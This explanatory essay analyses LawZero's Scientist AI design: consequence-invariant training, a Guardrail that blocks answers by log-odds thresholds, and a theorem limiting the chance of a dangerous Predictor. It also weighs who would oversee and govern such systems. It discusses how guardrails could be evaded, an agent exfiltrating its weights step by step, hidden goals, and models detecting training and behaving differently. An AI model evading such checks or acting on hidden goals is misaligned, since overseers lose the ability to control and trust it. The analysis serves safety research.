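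The system could return these hypotheses with its answer. An auditor would then see that the estimate depended on the login service, and an engineer could check whether the 20% was reasonable. The Explainer generates the hypotheses but does not assess whether they are true, so a persuasive but false explanation should get a low probability.

### Training without a stake in the result

LawZero's most distinctive rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as central to the safety case.

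If a Predictor announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A developer that later rewarded the Predictor for being right would favour versions whose forecasts make themselves come true. LawZero would instead train each version on a fixed set of existing records, and would not choose between versions by how well they did after release. The bank's failure could be added to the data for a later training run, but only as one more event for the system to explain.

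The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, and would train on questions such as what will happen if the system publishes a particular forecast. Training would correct it for departing from the evidence, whether the event was good or bad. Even a reward for preventing harm would break the rule, because it would give the Predictor a stake in the outcome, and it might learn to exaggerate a danger to stop something.

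Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rule with a counter that moves one step left or right at each turn. It moves right with whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Announcing any forecast in this range makes it accurate, so a Predictor could steer the counter without ever making a false forecast. For example, it could bring the counter to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the counter was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above.

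Consequence invariance rules out a Predictor that brings the counter to +10 from every starting point. The set-up is symmetric about zero, so a Predictor that pushes the counter right at +5 must push it equally hard to the left at −5. But the rule would still allow a Predictor that always pushed the counter towards zero, because that behaviour is also symmetric.

A half-trained Predictor will make lopsided mistakes and fail this symmetry test. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must not favour either side. They use this requirement to support a theorem about how unlikely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor.

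### The code around the Predictor

The Predictor only answers questions. A layer of ordinary code, the Scaffold, would receive requests, query the Predictor, use any other tools and decide what to release. Any goals would belong in this layer, where people can read them. The complete system could still be an agent. For example, an untrusted AI might propose actions, and the Scaffold would query the Predictor about each one.

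The Scaffold would sometimes have to choose which forecast to publish. Suppose that depositors stay calm if the system publishes a 5% risk of a bank run, but rush to withdraw their money if it publishes a 90% risk. Either forecast would prove accurate if published. Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold prefer the safer one as long as it follows explicit, audited criteria. If no forecast would remain accurate once published, it could release the one that came closest.

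The Guardrail is the Predictor used as a safety check. People describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates its probability twice, once assuming the system releases an answer and once assuming it withholds the answer. Vague wording should make the Guardrail more cautious, because a dangerous reading would raise the estimate of harm. The formal rule covers releasing answers, but Bengio and colleagues intend the same kind of check for actions. An agent would also need a safe fallback for when the Guardrail blocks an action.

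### Two cases at the Guardrail

The Guardrail compares the two estimates in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The rule is to withhold the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If releasing the answer would make harm less likely, the rule counts the difference as zero.

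Suppose that Corvane, the invented developer, installs a Guardrail with a threshold of 1, and a user asks its chatbot about a pathogen. The Predictor estimates the probability of a deliberate outbreak as 0.001 if the chatbot refuses and 0.004 if it answers. Answering raises the odds about fourfold and the log-odds by about 1.39, which is above the threshold, so the Guardrail blocks the answer.

Suppose one of Corvane's agents wants to install a patch on an unreliable service. The probability of an outage is 0.20 if the agent does nothing and 0.30 if it installs the patch. The log-odds rise by only about 0.54, so the Guardrail allows the patch. The last row of the table shows a riskier patch that the Guardrail would stop.

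| Proposed step | Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if allowed | Odds multiplied by | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about the pathogen | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4.0 | 1.39 | Blocked |
| Patch | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.54 | Allowed |
| Riskier patch | 0.20 | 0.41 | 2.8 | 1.02 | Blocked |

The patch that passes adds 10 percentage points to the probability of harm, while the blocked answer adds only 0.3, because the threshold is relative. A threshold of 1 blocks any step that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more, however small the initial odds. A step that raised the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.40 would just pass.

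A relative threshold suits catastrophes, which should be very unlikely unless the AI contributes to them. A rule that blocked only increases of more than one percentage point would have let the pathogen answer through. But the relative rule allows large absolute increases when harm is already likely, and it doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. Corvane would need to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, and could also limit the absolute increase. A limit of five percentage points would have stopped both patches.

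The rule also leaves out benefits. Lu and Bengio want the Predictor to estimate them so that the surrounding code can request human approval or further checks before a risky but useful step. The rule also treats withholding as the cautious choice, which may be wrong if attackers are already exploiting the fault the patch would repair. The Guardrail would let through a patch that lowered the risk, but it could not make the agent install one.

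Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.5 would all pass, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.13. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the total risk from everything the system releases. They suggest dividing this total like a budget, but leave the details to future work.

### What LawZero has built and tested

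The July paper is theoretical. It defines the parts of Scientist AI and states what they must do, but does not report a trained system.

| Part of the design | What the paper provides | What somebody still has to build or test |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of claims and facts | Rules and examples | Software that labels text reliably on a large scale |
| Predictor | A precise target and conditions for training | A trained Predictor that understands questions about facts in fields where it has seen mostly claims |
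| Explainer | Its role, and the rule about considering whether a claim is true | A trained Explainer whose hypotheses improve the answers |
| Consequence invariance | A formal definition, and a proof that the ideal posterior satisfies it | A practical training method that satisfies it |
| Guardrail | A rule for single answers | Suitable thresholds, and a way to control the total risk |

Bengio and colleagues say that tests of a model's answers can hardly establish consequence invariance, so it will be especially hard for an outsider to confirm. An auditor would need to see how LawZero, or a company using its method, had trained the Predictor. Other properties would be easier to test. Researchers could ask the Predictor about the same claim as something a person said and as a fact, and see whether it keeps the two apart. They could also reword or translate a question and check that the answer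 stays the same.

LawZero's overview of its research describes only one experiment, which used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, either by switching some of them off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off signals in this way during training, so a model might recognise when it is being trained and behave differently. This is a reason to be wary of using ordinary language models as checkers, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would be better.

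When 80,000 Hours suggested training a "scrappy" early version soon, Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan". He wants to show on small models, or by retraining existing ones, that the method makes a model more honest without making it less capable. Retraining an existing model would be quick, but it departs from the full design, in which the Predictor does not start from a language model already trained to imitate people. Bengio acknowledges that the mathematical guarantees would probably not apply to the early version, but he thinks it would still be useful alongside the companies' current monitors.

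Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. A developer that wanted a checker as capable as its agent would therefore need roughly twice the computing power, though Bengio thinks a Guardrail could need less because it specialises in predicting harm. He also plans a version of Scientist AI that can act, with similar safety guarantees. That version would need as much computing power as the leading models, and he says LawZero could not provide this without help from companies, governments or donors.

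## How far can a prediction-only AI be trusted as an overseer?

The case for trusting Scientist AI rests largely on a theorem from July 2026, which limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit depends on two quantities nobody has measured, and it does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. People would still have to decide which harms the system should prevent, how much risk to accept and who could overrule it.

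### The safety theorem

A neural network starts training from random settings, so two runs on the same data produce different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely a run is to produce a Predictor that would help bring about a particular serious harm, such as an AI system escaping human oversight.

Under this definition, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a given harm by more than a chosen limit. The increase is measured over the whole period of use, against a system that refuses every question. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a dangerous Predictor would raise the odds of the harm by more than about 10.5%. The estimate of harm comes from the ideal posterior, meaning the probabilities that correct reasoning from the training data would give.

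Bengio and colleagues group Predictors into narrow bands of similar training loss, the score for how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Their Theorem 5.26 then states that, at any step t of training,

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The left-hand side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at step t. R is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst band before training, when the settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

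In each band, the dangerous share starts at R or less and training multiplies it by at most C, so it never exceeds C × R. This holds for every band, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

Suppose that before training, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times as common. The chance of getting a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the theorem would give no useful limit, because the upper bound on that chance would be 1.

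The bands are necessary because almost every random network predicts badly. An average over all of them would reveal very little about the few accurate ones, the kind that training is meant to produce. Within a band, all the Predictors are about equally accurate, so it remains only to check whether their errors are of the dangerous kind.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor's answers should approach the ideal ones, and the guarded system should become as safe as it would be with a perfect Predictor. This does little to help an overseer judge an imperfect Predictor now, which is why the theorem covers every step of training.

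### Why coordinated errors should be rare

A Predictor can make errors on an enormous number of questions, most of which have nothing to do with the harm, such as whether it will rain in Montreal. To be dangerous, it must underestimate the risk on many of the Guardrail's queries while being accurate enough on everything else to stay in its band.

Suppose that an agent at Corvane, the invented developer, could copy its own weights to an outside server in ten steps, and that the Guardrail would stop it by recognising any one of them as dangerous. In a given band, one Predictor in 100 misjudges any particular step. The share that misses all ten depends on how the errors are related:

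| How the errors are related | Calculation | Share of Predictors that miss all ten |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.01¹⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Each miss gives the next a 50% chance | 0.01 × 0.5⁹ | About 1 in 51,000 |
| A single flaw causes all ten | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

Bengio and colleagues do a similar calculation for a Guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. The Guardrail would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, the probability of this is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But correlated errors can make R too large for the theorem to be useful. In the last row of the table, R would be at least 1 in 100 however many steps the plan had.

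Errors could realistically share a cause, because a neural network uses the same internal settings to answer every question. Corvane's Predictor might learn, for example, that requests that look like routine maintenance are harmless. This shortcut would nearly always give the right answer, but it could let through all ten steps. It could also raise C, since training tends to favour shortcuts that reduce the loss quickly. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a minimum share of safety questions in training, so that such shortcuts increase the loss. This will help only if those questions resemble the ones that arise when a real agent acts.

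Their more technical argument relies on geometry instead of independence. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, ten of which matter for the harm, and a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction in the space of questions. On average, those ten questions would account for 0.1% of the total squared error. If a Predictor were dangerous only when they accounted for at least 1%, the paper's formula would put the share of dangerous Predictors below 1 in 10³⁰. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not spread their errors so evenly. The advantage can disappear if the dangerous errors barely affect the training loss.

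### What the paper proves and what it assumes

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, provided that C is finite |
| R is small | Argued, but not established for any specific threat |
| C is small | Argued from the rule that training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers |
| A perfect Predictor would be safe behind the Guardrail | Assumed; somebody must check it for each harm and each use |
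| Nobody has rigged the training data or the initial probabilities | Assumed |
| Software can separate claims from facts | Set out as requirements, without a finished algorithm |

Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it. If they trained 300 Predictors and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of training runs produce a dangerous one. A regulator worried about a catastrophe would want a much lower figure, and nobody will train a frontier-sized model thousands of times to establish it. To confirm the claim, researchers would need a better argument about the structure of these networks or a better way of sampling them.

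Trust in the overseer also depends on labelling claims and facts correctly, and there is no algorithm for doing so. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would decide which sources to treat as verified, a whole database at a time, and that a small percentage of errors would probably make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are scattered, but a wrong decision about one database would mislabel all its records in the same way. The ideal posterior would then be wrong too, which the theorem does not rule out.

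The theorem concerns only a Predictor's own hidden tendencies. It does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, attackers who write questions to fool it, interactions between several Predictors, or the larger agentic systems that developers might build around a Predictor.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If Corvane's training data contain nothing about a new way of making a pathogen, the ideal posterior may rate instructions for it as harmless, and the Guardrail will then release them. The theorem defines danger by that same posterior, so the Predictor would not count as dangerous. An overseer has to care about such mistakes because they can kill as many people as deliberate deception can.

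The theorem is most reassuring about harms that require many coordinated errors. Bengio says the guarantee concerns goals that are both "challenging and harmful", which a random network could achieve only by extraordinary luck. It probably covers an AI escaping its developer's control, but may not cover a chatbot giving someone a dangerous recipe, because a single mistake by the Guardrail could be enough to allow that.

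### Could hidden goals still arise?

A network might develop goals that nobody rewarded. It could then answer accurately most of the time and understate risks only when that served those goals.

Bengio thinks earlier proposals for question-answering AI were especially prone to this problem, because their designers expected to reward the system for correctly predicting the future. Such a system could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, even by getting people to kill one another. Scientist AI's training would offer no such reward.

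Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden goal would be hard to conceal, because to cause a harm that is difficult to bring about, the network would have to keep giving wrong answers to safety questions, which would increase the training loss. If the training data did suggest that a hidden agent was at work, an honest Predictor should include that possibility in its estimates of harm, which would make the Guardrail more cautious. The hypotheses that the system gives with its answers should also include such an agent, so people could look for it.

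They concede that this works only for what the system can put into words. A network's internal signals may hold information that never appears in an explanation, and extracting it is an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Their reply gives good reasons to expect fewer hidden goals than in an AI trained by rewards, but it does not rule them out, and it relies on R and C being small for the cases that remain.

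### Must the checker match the agent?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some AI models no efficient outside filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or answers from harmless ones. This rules out a universal guarantee for outside filters but does not show that they usually fail.

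Ball and colleagues also raise a more practical objection to Scientist AI. Its designers acknowledge that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks. But if developers had a trustworthy AI that was equally capable and cost about the same to run, they would have little reason to use the untrusted one.

In the long run, Bengio also plans to replace untrusted agents with agents built on the Predictor, in which one network would both choose actions and judge their risks. Training would steer it away from actions whose risks it could not estimate well. He offers the Guardrail as a stopgap. He told 80,000 Hours that a "completely adversarial case is hopeless", because no neural network is perfect and an agent trained to get past a Guardrail will eventually succeed.

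This is a serious limitation for an outside overseer, which would mostly check agents that others had trained. A developer could accidentally make its agent better at evasion by training it on records of what the Guardrail had refused. An overseer could forbid this but would need to see the training records to enforce the rule.

An imperfect Guardrail would still be useful against agents that nobody has trained to evade it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, pointed out that even a less intelligent checker has the advantage of being independent.

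### Why developers may prefer agents

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that companies that let their AI explore the world will stay ahead of those that do not. It also argues that an AI cannot learn what causes what without acting. For example, medical records may show that patients who take a drug recover more often, but this could be because healthier patients are more likely to take it. An experiment could settle whether the drug helps.

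A commenter replied that an AI can do a lot with simple assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that this would make it an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. Bengio gives a better reply, which is that the Predictor could learn from records of experiments and of other agents' actions. The code around it could choose new experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty, and the Guardrail would check that they were safe. But the whole system would then be an agent, which the theorem does not cover.

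The commercial objection is harder to answer without a trained system. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size, because it would reason about causes and so cope better with unfamiliar situations. If he is right, companies will want it anyway. He says they have so far been too absorbed in competing with one another to consider a different approach, and that they lack attention more than money. He expects the first customers to be in fields where mistakes have especially serious consequences, such as banking and the military.

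A developer can add a Guardrail much more easily than it can give up its agents. But a Guardrail that often blocks useful actions will annoy customers, so the developer will be tempted to loosen it.

### Who would set the rules?

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the Predictor could predict whether an action would violate a moral principle but would not care about the principle. The system's designers, not the Predictor, would mark which outcomes count as harmful.

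One example of harm that Bengio and colleagues give is an excessive concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor's hands. Someone has to decide how much is excessive. Corvane would probably choose a higher figure than its competitors, and a government might exempt itself. The Guardrail also won't check for harms that nobody has listed.

People also choose the risk threshold. In the July paper, the designer sets the limit on total risk, whereas Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the threshold for blocking an answer is "something that society decides", depending on the kind of harm. He did not explain how society would decide this or make a developer obey the decision.

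A small change to the threshold could release a dangerous answer. Corvane's Guardrail, with a threshold of 1, blocked an answer about a pathogen because it would have raised the log-odds of an outbreak by 1.39. At a threshold of 1.5, the same Guardrail would release it. A lower threshold would prevent more outbreaks but also block more legitimate medical research. The Predictor could estimate both effects, but its estimates would not settle how much research is worth how many lives. Somebody would also have to check those estimates independently, since they come from the system whose limits are in question.

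Whoever runs the system could also reword a harm, leave some actions unchecked or remove the Guardrail altogether. The paper does not say who should audit the code around the Predictor. If Corvane ran its own Guardrail, an auditor would need a record that Corvane could not alter, listing every blocked action and every change to the settings. An outside operator would be harder for Corvane to bypass, but it would see customers' conversations and could shut down Corvane's service by mistake.

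People also need a way to challenge the system's mistakes. A vaccine researcher whose question the Guardrail blocked would receive only a symbol meaning "no prediction". The system's hypotheses might show why it blocked the question, but publishing them could help attackers rephrase their questions to get past the Guardrail. A small panel could read the hypotheses in confidence and decide whether the researcher should get the answer. The panel should also be able to correct a badly worded description of a harm, or the Guardrail will block the next researcher too.

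The panel, like any board that waits for complaints, would rarely hear about dangerous answers that the Guardrail let through. So it would also have to examine a sample of released answers, and would need its own experts for this.

### Bengio's proposal for nonprofit laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, written before he founded LawZero, Bengio (2023) proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person chose those goals. He argued that humanity needed this "Plan B" because regulation would be late or imperfect and some people would ignore it.

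The laboratories would get most of their money from governments but be independent of them. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set rules for governance and safety, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the funding. It would also work with a global body, such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries did not end up with all the power.

Bengio rejected for-profit laboratories because investors would press them to gain market share and keep discoveries from competitors. He noted that an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, which is still the main commercial objection to Scientist AI. He did not want governments to run the laboratories either, since they might use the technology for military or economic dominance, or against political opponents at home.

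He wanted several laboratories so that no single failure would be fatal. If one of the democracies collapsed, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others could respond with systems of similar ability. This depends on the laboratories sharing their advances, which would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

The five tests show how far this proposal is from a plan for overseeing companies:

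| Test | The proposed laboratories |
|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Unspecified, though the member democracies would negotiate the rules |
| Who pays them? | Mostly governments |
| What may they see? | One another's research, with no stated right to inspect companies |
| What may they publish? | Little about their defensive methods |
| What can they stop? | Nothing at a company |

The secrecy is deliberate, because Bengio feared that criminals or a rogue AI would use published methods to get around the defences. That fear is reasonable, but secrecy would leave the public unable to tell whether the laboratories were doing good work or keeping to their mission. The laboratories would need outside inspectors with access to the confidential research, much as companies do now.

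Bengio has since put more emphasis on joint control by governments. Bengio (2025) argued in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* that the world should manage the technology as a global public good. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposed that a coalition of perhaps ten governments should have the final say over the most advanced systems, even if companies helped to build them. Its members would promise to develop AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. They would also need ways to verify that other members were keeping these promises.

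Wiblin objected that such a coalition might oppress the rest of the world, or that one member might seize control of it. Governments do not always represent their own people either, and unlike companies, they have armies. Bengio replied that the coalition should start with democracies that agree on a clear mission, and admit other countries later. He argued that ten governments would be harder to corrupt than one, but did not claim the arrangement was certain to work.

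He regards these political questions as at least as urgent as the technical ones. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to take power was now probably a more likely disaster than losing control of AI, because he could see a technical way to keep control. An honest Predictor would not prevent such a takeover if the group controlled the Guardrail.

One of Bengio's laboratories could build and maintain a Guardrail for Corvane. The laboratory should not also set the threshold and hear the appeals, because it would then be judging complaints about its own product. A legislature or regulator could set the threshold and require Corvane to install the Guardrail, and a separate panel could hear the appeals.
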